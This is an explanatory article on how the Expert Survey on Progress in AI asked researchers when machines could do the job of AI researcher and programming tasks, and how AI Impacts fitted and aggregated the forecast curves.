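# AI researcher and programmer jobs in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

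## What is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it four times since 2016 with collaborators at several universities, each time inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The questions cover when machines will be able to do what people do, how fast the field is moving, and how good or bad advanced AI could be for humanity. A smaller part of the survey deals with jobs. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked when machines could take over the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and respondents put the AI researcher last. The list did not include programmers, though several questions about single tasks involve writing code.

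In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue that AI researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses about AI's future because they know the technology and have watched it change. They add the large caveat that the respondents are experts in AI research who may have no particular skill at forecasting and may know little about the non-technical factors that speed AI up or slow it down.

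*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, had already addressed a stronger version of this objection. It cites a long-term study of political experts, whose predictions were worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues reply that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular even though nobody could foresee the individual breakthroughs, and that the average of many people's guesses tends to beat the guess of one person picked at random. This is only partly convincing, because regular trends only help respondents who consult them, and the 2016 questionnaire took about twelve minutes, leaving little time to do so. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues more modestly that governments and companies already act on guesses about AI, usually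 unstated ones, and that it is often better to make the guesses of many well-informed people public. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates.

The question about AI researchers is a slightly special case because someone who publishes on machine learning knows both the technology and the job. When asked about surgeons, the same person knows the technology but probably very little about surgery.

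### The four waves

The first wave of the survey went out in 2016 to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. According to Grace, the resulting paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with a questionnaire that Grace (2022) described in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* as close to the 2016 one as practical. She posted the first results from 2022 on 4 August, the day after the survey closed.

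The 2023 wave was much bigger because AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It also came after the launch of ChatGPT and a year of public argument about AI. Surveying a different population could by itself shift the results, so the team compared respondents from the four new venues with those from the original two and found that their opinions were similar.

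AI Impacts published the results of the newest wave, from 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, about 21 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, dates the fieldwork to December 2024 and the publication to September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same dates. At the end of October 2025, Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". The 1,580 researchers in the title are those who remained in the analysis. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, from which the team removed those of people it had invited by mistake.

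| Wave | Fielding dates | Respondents | Main publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 352 | Grace and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | Grace and colleagues, October 2025 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | Grace and colleagues, October 2025 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | AI Impacts, September 2026 |

AI Impacts reports well over a thousand more respondents for the 2023 wave than for the 2024 wave, which contradicts its description of the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

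Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released an earlier version of the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024, and many articles still cite it. The journal version of October 2025 is the better reference because it covers 2022 and 2023 side by side. Numbers can differ a little between write-ups of the same survey wave. For instance, Grace's first post on the 2022 results gives 2059 for a date that the journal paper gives as 2060.

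AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical from wave to wave, apart from some additions and small edits to keep task descriptions accurate, so forecasts can be compared over time. Each wave went to people who had published in the chosen venues the year before, so the survey does not follow a fixed group. When a forecast changes between 2022 and 2023, the change may come partly from researchers changing their minds and partly from new people entering the field.

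### Every task and every occupation

Two ideas of "machines can do everything" run through the survey, and the job questions belong to one of them.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, in the survey's wording, "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A person working with an AI tool does not qualify, however productive the pair, because the machine must be unaided. A machine that outperforms a person at ten times the price does not qualify either, because it must be both better and cheaper. Respondents are asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so a task that machines could do still counts even if the law forbids it or customers refuse it. They are also asked to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

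This definition is demanding. The 2016 team adapted it from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Other things being equal, respondents given the easier definition should predict earlier dates, so results from surveys that use it are not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition also sets aside whether machines are actually adopted and any advantages of being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

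A school cook plans menus, orders and chops vegetables, keeps soup from burning, and notices when a child with a nut allergy has picked up the wrong tray. A respondent who reads "every task" is likely to go through a list like this and ask when a machine could do the last item, while one who reads "every occupation" pictures the cook and asks when machines could run the whole kitchen. Someone could imagine a machine for each task and still doubt that machines could run the kitchen on a day when a delivery doesn't arrive and two people are off sick.

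Strictly, though, coping with that day is also a task. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. Grace and colleagues likewise argue in the journal paper that reaching HLMI should mean FAOL has arrived or is close, whether an occupation is one complex task or a bundle of smaller ones. FAOL's definition even sounds slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job, not that they can already do it.

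Respondents do not answer as if this were so. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 they placed FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, and Portfolio puts the difference in the 2024 wave at 56 years. The journal paper offers no settled explanation, but it notes two differences between the questions besides the key word. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Neither difference seems large enough to account for six decades, but nobody has isolated their effects.

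The question about the job of AI researcher is in the same block as FAOL and uses the same definition of "fully automatable", so its date can reasonably be compared with the dates for surgeon, truck driver and FAOL. A comparison with the HLMI date would also reflect whatever causes the sixty-year gap between HLMI and FAOL.

### What a 50% year is

To forecast when something will happen, ESPAI respondents each give three pairs of a year and the probability that it will have happened by that year, rather than naming a single year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn these pairs into a curve.

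F(t) is the probability a respondent gives that the event will have happened by the end of year t. It starts near 0, because the event has not happened yet, and climbs towards 1 over time. It never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The 10% year is the year F reaches 0.1, and the 50% and 90% years are defined the same way. AI Impacts averages all respondents' curves into an aggregate forecast, and the dates in headlines are usually the 50% years of that forecast.

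In the 2023 wave, the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This means that HLMI was forecast to be as likely to arrive by 2047 as later, not that AI researchers expect it in 2047 itself. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by year t, the probability of arrival during that year is F(t) − F(t−1). Between 2027 and 2047, F(t) rose by 40 percentage points, or 2 points a year on average, so the forecast chance of arrival in 2047 itself was perhaps 1% or 2%.

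For FAOL, the aggregate forecast rises even more slowly. In 2023 it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, an average increase of about half a percentage point a year. Because the curve is so flat, a modest change in respondents' probabilities can move the 50% year by decades.

A single year also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. One respondent might say that machines have a 10% chance of being able to do some job by 2040, a 50% chance by 2047 and a 90% chance by 2055, while another answers 2027, 2047 and 2120. If machines still can't do the job in 2060, the first respondent would be badly surprised but the second would not. The second also sees a 10% chance that machines can do the job by 2027, which may matter more than the 50% year to anyone planning a career or a law.

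A single outcome can rarely prove a forecast of this kind wrong. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and that forecast could still have been reasonable if HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year. A fair test needs many forecasts, to check whether roughly half of the events given a 50% chance by some date have happened by then. The survey's questions about individual tasks allow something like this test, because respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing many of those tasks within a decade of being asked. The 2016 team pointed this out at the time. Most of the forecasts for whole jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, are too far in the future for such a test.

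### Most respondents never saw the job questions

The respondent counts in the table above are higher than the number of people who answered any one question. To cover more topics without lengthening the questionnaire, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023 each person made forecasts for four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers, and the block with the four occupations and FAOL received 774, or 28% of the 2,778 people who took part.

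The survey assigned questions at random, so the 774 respondents should not differ systematically from the full sample. But by the usual rule of thumb, an average over 774 people has a sampling error nearly twice as large as an average over 2,778.

Grace's figures for 2023 show that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a standard question answered it. Even the most skipped question, which asked how many years it would take until the occupation of AI researcher became automatable, had an answer from 90% of those who saw it. These rates rule out some critics' view that the smaller counts mean respondents skipped questions in large numbers.

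## What were respondents asked about the jobs of AI researcher and programmer?

AI Impacts asked respondents directly about the job of AI researcher. It asked about programming only through questions about tasks, which use a different standard for success.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is the full questionnaire for that wave. The first of its seven parts came in several versions. Some respondents got a direct question about HLMI, while others got a series of questions about jobs that ended with FAOL. Different people therefore gave the dates for AI researcher and for HLMI, so no respondent had to reconcile the two.

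The job questions had the working title "HLMI via jobs". In the paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues likewise describe the question about all occupations as one of three ways to elicit HLMI forecasts. The four named jobs seem to have been included mainly to lead up to that question, which may be why the list is so short and leaves out an occupation as common as programming.

### The job questions in order

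Respondents first read the definition of a fully automatable job, which is one that unaided machines could do better and more cheaply than people. They were also told to ignore any advantage of being human and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Under the second instruction, the job of AI researcher could count as fully automatable in 2040 even if universities kept hiring people and the law required a human to approve every large experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, contradicts this instruction by describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Cost is part of the definition, but a machine that could do the work more cheaply counts even if nobody has bought one.

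For the same reason, a date for AI researcher is not a forecast of when AI researchers will lose their jobs. Employers might keep people on long after machines could replace them, or employment could fall much earlier if one researcher with good tools can do work that used to take five.

After the definition came a grid with a row for each of the four named jobs and a final row for AI researcher. Respondents filled in three numbers for each job. The introduction to the grid calls these "present-day occupations", so respondents were supposed to consider the job of AI researcher as it was when they took the survey. If machines take over today's research work and people with the same job title start doing something new, the present-day job has still become fully automatable.

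The next question was a write-in. Respondents named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave three numbers for that job too. They could write "programmer" here, and this was the only job question where that occupation could come up by name.

In the last question, respondents again gave three numbers, this time about FAOL. The question referred to "all occupations", without the earlier restriction to present-day ones. A respondent could reasonably include jobs that don't exist yet, which would make FAOL come later than the automation of the last of today's jobs. At the end, respondents could use two optional boxes to comment on how they had interpreted the questions and which considerations had mattered to them.

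A respondent who answered everything entered 18 numbers and one job title. AI Impacts estimated that the whole 2022 questionnaire took a median of around 15 minutes. A respondent who spent three minutes on the job questions would have averaged about ten seconds per number.

These respondents also had to decide how to account for disasters, because only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. For example, someone who saw a 15% chance that a war or a permanent ban would end AI research for good could not consistently name a year by which the job had a 90% chance of being fully automatable.

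In the next part of the questionnaire, some respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts asked them how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, but did not ask when AI systems would be doing that much of the research.

### Two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts randomly gave half of the respondents the fixed-probabilities framing and the other half the fixed-years framing. Each person kept the same framing throughout the survey.

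In the fixed-probabilities framing, the grid's columns were a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%), and respondents entered numbers of years. Someone might have entered 10, 30 and 80 in the row for AI researcher. In the fixed-years framing, the columns were 10, 20 and 50 years, and respondents entered percentages. A person with the same beliefs might have entered 10%, 30% and 70%.

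Respondents who get the fixed-years framing tend to give later forecasts, even though both sets of numbers describe points on one curve and so, in principle, the framing shouldn't matter.

The fixed-years framing is also limited because its last column is 50 years ahead, which matters more for AI researcher than for truck driver. A respondent who thinks machines have an even chance of doing AI research in 90 years can enter, say, 25% in that column, but can't enter the 90-year estimate. Analysts have to estimate that person's 50% year from a fitted curve.

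The HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40 years instead. Grace and colleagues explain in the journal paper that the 40 got into an earlier wave by mistake, and that they kept it for consistency between waves. Their paper on the 2016 wave conflicts with this account, giving the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50 without separating HLMI from the other questions. The later journal paper is probably more reliable about 2016, since it deals with the discrepancy directly.

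### Programmer was never on the list

The list did not include programmer, software developer or any similar job in 2016, 2022 or 2023. The 2016 paper's table of job forecasts by region has rows only for the four named jobs and full automation. The 2022 questionnaire has the same four jobs in both framings, and Grace and colleagues name the same four for the 2023 wave.

It is less clear which jobs the 2024 survey named. Portfolio reports a new forecast for all occupations, so AI Impacts must have asked about FAOL again, but the article gives no list of named jobs. The list probably stayed the same, since AI Impacts usually changes little between waves.

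Most AI researchers write code, but the jobs of AI researcher and programmer only partly overlap. A programmer may spend the day working out why a twenty-year-old payroll system pays some people twice, and an AI researcher may never do anything like that. Showing that machines could do everything AI researchers do therefore wouldn't be enough to show that they could do everything programmers do. Machines that could replace every programmer might also still be poor at deciding which experiment to run.

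### What counts as an AI researcher's job?

In the row for AI researcher, respondents saw only the job title, although AI Impacts described many of the tasks in its survey at length. The item about the computer game Starcraft 2 lists what makes the game hard, such as its huge number of possible actions and the need for long-term strategy. The item about folding laundry specifies that the machine must match the median employee of a clothing store.

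AI researchers do very different work. A doctoral student might spend a week finding out why a training run keeps crashing. A professor might write grant applications and supervise eight students, while a manager at a company decides which of three projects gets the computers. A respondent who pictured the student may well have given an earlier date than one who pictured the manager. Later in the questionnaire, AI Impacts asked respondents whether they were AI researchers, again without defining the term.

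The instruction to ignore aspects of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself is also harder to apply to research than to AI Impacts' example of serving on a jury, where it is fairly obvious what to ignore. If students prefer a human supervisor, one respondent might ignore supervision for that reason, while another might count it as work that machines have to master. Similarly, choosing research questions could be a skill that machines will learn like any other, or a decision that people should make because they have to live with the results.

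"Unaided" is also ambiguous. Human researchers rarely work without direction, because supervisors suggest topics and companies set priorities. If a person gives a machine a research question and the machine does everything else, some respondents would call the machine unaided and others would not. The second group should give later dates, because they also require the machine to come up with the question.

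The standard that machines have to meet is also unclear. "Better" could mean better than a typical researcher or better than the best ones, and machines could reach those two levels decades apart. "More cheaply" depends on whether the comparison is with a doctoral student's stipend or a senior salary at a large company. Respondents also had to decide how to treat the cost of experiments. Human researchers need computers for their experiments too, so it would make sense to compare only the cost of the researcher, but the question doesn't specify this.

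Two respondents with identical views about future machines could therefore give quite different dates. The answers still have some use, because most people have a rough idea of what an AI researcher does.

### The tasks closest to programming and research

The questions about programming are in the questionnaire's section on tasks. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022, and only one required a machine to write code. In 2023 it added seven tasks. Five involve building software or doing machine learning research, and the other two are solving a famous open problem in mathematics and installing the wiring in a house.

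| Task | First asked | What the machine starts with | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2016 | A definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort | Write short, efficient, readable code for the algorithm |
| Payment website | 2023 | A set of specifications | Build the whole site from scratch, including secure payments |
| Security flaw | 2023 | A one-sentence description of the task | Find and fix a flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users |
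| Fine-tuned language model | 2023 | A one-sentence description of the task | Download an open-source model and train it further, so that it scores better on a benchmark chosen in advance |
| Replication | 2023 | A study from a leading machine learning conference | Repeat the study to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge |
| New study | 2023 | A one-sentence research question | Do the research and write a paper that a leading conference could accept |

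For the Python task, respondents had to suppose that the system receives only a definition and some examples of quicksort at work. Quicksort is a standard method for sorting a list: pick one item, put everything smaller before it and everything larger after it, then do the same with each part. The system has to work out the method from the examples and write it as a program, even though any programming textbook contains the code. It is debatable whether a language model trained on thousands of copies of quicksort would count, because respondents could take "only" to cover the training data or just the request.

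AI Impacts refined its questions about the tasks it added in 2023 through several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The descriptions of these tasks are more precise than the job questions about what help the machine may get, which the word "unaided" leaves vague. Each description specifies what the machine receives at the start and rules out further human input.

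### Feasible tasks and fully automatable jobs

Respondents judged tasks and jobs by different criteria. A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...". Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so.

A task can therefore be feasible even if no existing machine can do it, as long as a leading lab could build one that can within a year. Cost hardly affects feasibility either. If a lab could spend a year and $200 million on a system that writes acceptable machine learning papers, and each paper then cost $1 million to produce, the task of running a study and writing it up would be feasible. But the job of AI researcher would not be fully automatable, because people do the same work for much less.

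The required quality differs too. A machine has to do a job better than human workers, whereas each task has its own standard, and some of these are fairly low. For example, a machine passes one task by finding and fixing a single security flaw in a popular program, even if it misses a hundred others and would be a poor replacement for a company's security engineers.

A respondent could therefore expect machines to build a payment website within five years and still think it will take fifty years to automate programming as a job. These forecasts would be consistent even if the respondent thought building websites was a large part of what programmers do.

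The new-study task comes closest to the job of AI researcher, since it runs from a research question to a finished paper. But a person has already chosen the question, and the machine only has to succeed at one study. It doesn't have to decide what to work on next, review other people's papers or recognize months into a project that the project was a mistake.

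## How do many people's answers become one year?

AI Impacts combines hundreds of answers into one year by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three numbers, averaging the curves, and finding the year when the average reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues used this method for the 2016 wave, and AI Impacts kept it for 2022 and 2023. It works best for events that respondents expect fairly soon. Respondents put the automation of the AI researcher job decades away, so a good part of that result comes from the shape of the fitted curves rather than from the numbers they entered.

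### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts treats a respondent's three answers as points on a curve and fits a gamma distribution to them. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, with the density

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where t is the number of years from the survey. The probability F(t) that the event has happened within t years is the area under f between 0 and t. Γ(k), the gamma function, is a constant that makes the total area equal to 1.

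That leaves two parameters to choose for each respondent. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the time taken to reach any given probability. The shape, k, determines how the chance of the event happening in the next year, if it hasn't happened yet, changes over time. If k is 1, the curve is exponential and that chance stays constant. If k is above 1, the chance starts low and rises. If k is below 1, it starts high and falls, which leaves a long tail of very late dates.

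In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues chose k and θ by least squares, meaning they used the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's. Two parameters are enough to match two points exactly but usually not three, so most curves miss at least one answer slightly.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can match the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never be able to do AI research.

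### Averaging the curves

Suppose only three people answered. Ana gives a 50% chance within 15 years, Ben within 40 and Chloe within 200. To keep the arithmetic short, assume all three curves are exponential, so F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the person's 50% point.

| | 50% point | Chance within 41 years | Chance within 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 years | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Ben | 40 years | 50.9% | 51.7% |
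| Chloe | 200 years | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| Average | | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The average probability reaches 50% between 41 and 42 years. Averaging the three 50% points would have given 85 years, because Chloe's 200 would have pulled the result up. AI Impacts averages probabilities, which limits her influence because the lowest probability she can contribute for any year is 0%.

If Chloe answers "never", her curve stays at 0% and the other two have to add up to 150%. They reach 90.5% + 58.7% = 149.2% within 51 years and 91.0% + 59.4% = 150.4% within 52 years. This moves the 50% point to about 52 years, only ten years later than before, even though a third of the sample has gone from 200 years to never. The later part of the forecast changes much more, because the average can't rise above 67% and so never reaches 80% or 90%.

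In its write-up of the 2022 wave, AI Impacts calls the average an "equal mixture" of the individual distributions. The aggregate forecast is the distribution of years that would result from picking a respondent at random and then drawing a year at random from that person's curve. It doesn't have to match any one respondent's beliefs.

The published charts also show a narrow band around the average. Grace and colleagues calculated the 2016 band by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 new samples from their respondents, with some people appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and recalculated the average each time. The band shows how much the average might change with a different set of respondents. With a large enough sample, it would be narrow even if half the respondents said ten years and half said never.

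### Why the date for AI researcher depends on the tail

If someone in the fixed-years framing gives a 40% chance within 50 years, their 50% year comes from the fitted curve and depends on their answers for the earlier dates. The table shows three invented respondents who give the same probability for 50 years.

| Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Shape k | Fitted 50% point | Fitted 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
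| 3%, 11%, 40% | 2 | 61 years | 141 years |
| 10%, 18%, 40% | 1 | 68 years | 225 years |
| 19%, 26%, 40% | 0.5 | 83 years | 492 years |

The person in the last row is the most optimistic about the next two decades but gets the latest 50% point, because their answers rise by only 14 percentage points between year 20 and year 50 and the gamma curve keeps rising slowly after that. The respondent might have agreed with 83 years or expected a breakthrough in year 60, but the survey had no question about this.

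How often this matters varies by job. Adamczewski gives the raw answers for retail salesperson in 2023, where the median answers in the fixed-years framing were a 50% chance by 2043 and 90% by 2073. So at least half of these people gave probabilities on both sides of their 50% year, or reached 50% even sooner. For FAOL, the median answer for 2073 was only 10%, so most people's 50% year had to come from the curve. AI researcher is somewhere between the two, since respondents expected it later than retail salesperson and earlier than FAOL.

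The aggregate also relies on extrapolation if it reaches 50% more than 50 years after the survey. At that date, the values for all respondents in the fixed-years framing, about half of the sample, are extrapolated. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing can name any date, so their answers provide more information for fitting their curves.

Extrapolation is hardest when someone's answers are all zeros. Adamczewski's figures imply that at least 15% of the fixed-years respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance even by 2073. Any gamma curve that stays near zero for the first 50 years fits three zeros almost perfectly, whether it rises after 100 years or after 10,000. The answers give no basis for choosing between these curves, so the choice may depend on technical details such as where the fitting software starts its search. These people are about 7% or 8% of everyone who answered the FAOL question,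 enough to move the aggregate by several percentage points. The share who entered only zeros for AI researcher is probably smaller, because anyone who rules out automating that job within 50 years should rule out FAOL too.

### Which answers were removed or changed

Before fitting any curves, the team cleaned the data. Grace and colleagues list the rules for 2023 in an appendix to the journal paper, with counts that cover tasks, jobs, HLMI and FAOL together:

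| Problem | What the team did | Answers removed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall over time | Removed the answer | 555 |
| Probabilities add up to 100%, from someone who also gave falling ones elsewhere | Removed the answer | 117 |
| No numeric probability | Removed the answer | 21 |
| No numeric year | Removed the answer, unless it meant "never" | 95 |
| Incomplete | Removed the answer | 568 |
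| A number between 2000 and 3000 where the question asked for a number of years | Subtracted 2023 | None |
| "Never", "infinity" or similar | Replaced with 100,000,000 years | None |

In total, 1,356 of 17,793 answers were removed, or just under 8%. In 2022, about 4% were removed for the same kinds of problems. The appendix puts the number of people who gave falling probabilities at 206 in one place and 196 in another.

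The rule about adding up to 100% deals with a more understandable mistake than falling probabilities, which are logically impossible. Someone who enters 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years may mean a 20% chance in the first decade, another 30% in the second and the rest later. The correct entries would then be 20%, 50% and 100%. Read as entered, the answers put the 50% chance at 50 years instead of 20. The team removed such answers only if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere, so even someone who made this mistake every time stayed in the data if they never gave falling probabilities, which pushed the forecast later.

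Converting calendar years is sensible, since a person who types 2033 almost certainly means ten years from 2023. But if someone really meant 2,500 years, the conversion changed their answer to 477. This could only affect people who gave very distant dates, and its effect on the 50% year would be small.

### Does the treatment of "never" matter?

Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the value they used for "never" in 2023. This may be surprising, because the value was so large (100,000,000 years). The raw averages that Adamczewski published allow a rough check of the claim.

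In the fixed-probabilities framing, the average answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were about 508,000, 784,000 and 1.01 million years. The medians were 40, 70 and 100 years, so a few enormous values must account for nearly all of each average. Around 390 people answered in this framing, and each "never" would add about 256,000 years to the average. The averages are therefore consistent with two, three and four people answering "never", respectively, or fewer if someone typed a huge number.

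Four people are about 0.5% of the 774 who answered the FAOL question in either framing, so whatever value replaces their answers, they can't move the aggregate by more than about half a percentage point. The curve rises by roughly half a point a year before it reaches 50%, so this could shift the 50% point by about a year, perhaps slightly more where the curve flattens. Any realistic value would shift it even less. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, replacing "never" with 100,000,000 years gives a 50% point of 51.7 years, and replacing it with 10,000 gives 51.4.

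The claim therefore holds for the 50% year but is weaker for later parts of the curve. In Adamczewski's version of the original method, the FAOL forecast takes more than 700 years to rise from 50% to 80%, so half a percentage point in that range corresponds to about 12 years on average.

In 2022 the team instead replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, so the effect of one person's "never" depended on how extreme somebody else's answer was. If the largest answer had been 500 years, Chloe's "never" would have produced a 50% point of 47 years instead of 52. Grace and colleagues don't give the 2022 maximum. If "never" was as rare in 2022 as in 2023, the change of rule could explain only a tiny part of the 48-year drop in the FAOL date between the two waves.

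Missing answers may matter more for the AI researcher job. In 2023, almost 10% of the people who saw the fixed-probabilities question about this job, roughly forty people, left it blank. Some may have had no idea, and others may have thought "never" and not known how to enter it. If all forty had meant "never" and the team had counted them that way, the aggregate would be about 47% or 48% in the year where it now reaches 50%.

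### The 2024 reanalysis

Adamczewski returned to the 2023 data in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which AI Impacts published in December 2024. The original analysis ran on a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski wrote new code that, according to the report, anyone can use for their own analyses.

He objects to summing up the survey in a single median year because it hides how uncertain the forecast is and how much respondents disagree. Even in a very short summary, he would give at least the 20% and 80% years. He also thinks that publishing separate dates for HLMI and FAOL lets readers pick the one they like. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the January 2024 preprint, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of them gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it leans toward HLMI. *experts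 ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a LessWrong post about the reanalysis, makes the point in its title.

Adamczewski found that the gamma curve fitted some respondents' answers very badly, and he estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Least squares allows this because it penalizes a miss of a few percentage points near 99% no more than the same miss near 50%. The fitted curve often matches two answers closely and the third poorly.

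Adamczewski also tried a different measure of error, log loss, which penalizes misses near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He tried other standard families, including the Weibull distribution, and "flexible" curves of his own that pass through all three points. The aggregate hardly changed, and he says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the gamma fits were acceptable. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the worst misses were all on the 10% or 90% answer, which should limit the error in a 50% year.

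The choice of average made a bigger difference. Averaging years instead of probabilities fails because a few enormous answers dominate the result. Another option is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% makes this average zero, and many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%.

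Adamczewski settled on the median, which takes the middle probability in each year. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, the middle curve is always Ben's:

| Method | 20% point | 50% point | 80% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the curves | 11 years | 42 years | 173 years |
| Median of the curves | 13 years | 40 years | 93 years |

The median is later at first and earlier towards the end, because Ana no longer pulls the early part up and Chloe no longer pulls the late part down. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four jobs. It is debatable whether the median is an improvement. If Chloe changes her answer to "never", the median doesn't move, so it is stable but doesn't reflect how far away her date is. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is better as "very low".

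He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he thought both questions describe roughly the same event. His preferred forecast also uses the median and the flexible curves.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

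The FAOL date of 2110 is six years earlier than the journal paper's 2116, although the method is supposed to be the same. Adamczewski doesn't explain the difference. The two calculations agree for HLMI.

Pooling moves the 50% year to 2073, between the two original dates. The 80% year becomes 2103, which is earlier than for either question under the original method. Pooling alone could not produce this, and the choice of curve had little effect, so it must come almost entirely from using the median. The range Adamczewski recommends, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103, therefore looks more certain at the far end partly because it uses the median, the choice he trusts least. Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently, in which case the pooled date describes no single event. Portfolio still gives separate 50% years for HLMI and FAOL when reporting the 2024 wave.

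For the four jobs, which include AI researcher, Adamczewski reran only part of the analysis. He plotted the average and the median for each job but kept the gamma curves and least squares. His text gives no new dates. He could not have pooled the answers for AI researcher in the same way, because the survey has no second question about when machines will be able to do every task in that job.

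## When did respondents expect AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job?

The 50% year for AI researcher was somewhere between 2096 and 2140 in the 2016 wave. By 2023 it had moved earlier, to somewhere between 2053 and 2116. The ranges are this wide because the journal paper by Grace and colleagues plots the 2022 and 2023 dates for the four jobs as points in charts, without printing the numbers. The paper does print the FAOL date for every wave, so FAOL is a useful comparison.

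| 50% year (years from the survey) | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 (11) | 2035 or later* | About 2035* (12) |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 (15) | After 2031* | 2031 to 2035* (8 to 12) |
| Surgeon | 2053 (37) | After 2053* | 2053 to 2116* (30 to 93) |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140* (80 to 124) | 2066 to 2140* (44 to 118) | 2053 to 2116* (30 to 93) |
| FAOL | 2138 (122) | 2164 (142) | 2116 (93) |
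| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 (20) | 2050 (28) | 2037 (14) |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

*Not a published figure, but a limit that follows from other published results.

The 2016 range for AI researcher comes from a breakdown by the region where respondents were undergraduates. Grace and colleagues' paper on that wave gives the 50% point as 80 years for Europe, 109 years for Asia and 124 years for North America. The overall forecast is an average of these groups' curves. All three curves are below 50% before year 80 and above it after year 124, so the overall 50% point must lie between those years, unless the small number of respondents from other regions gave very different answers.

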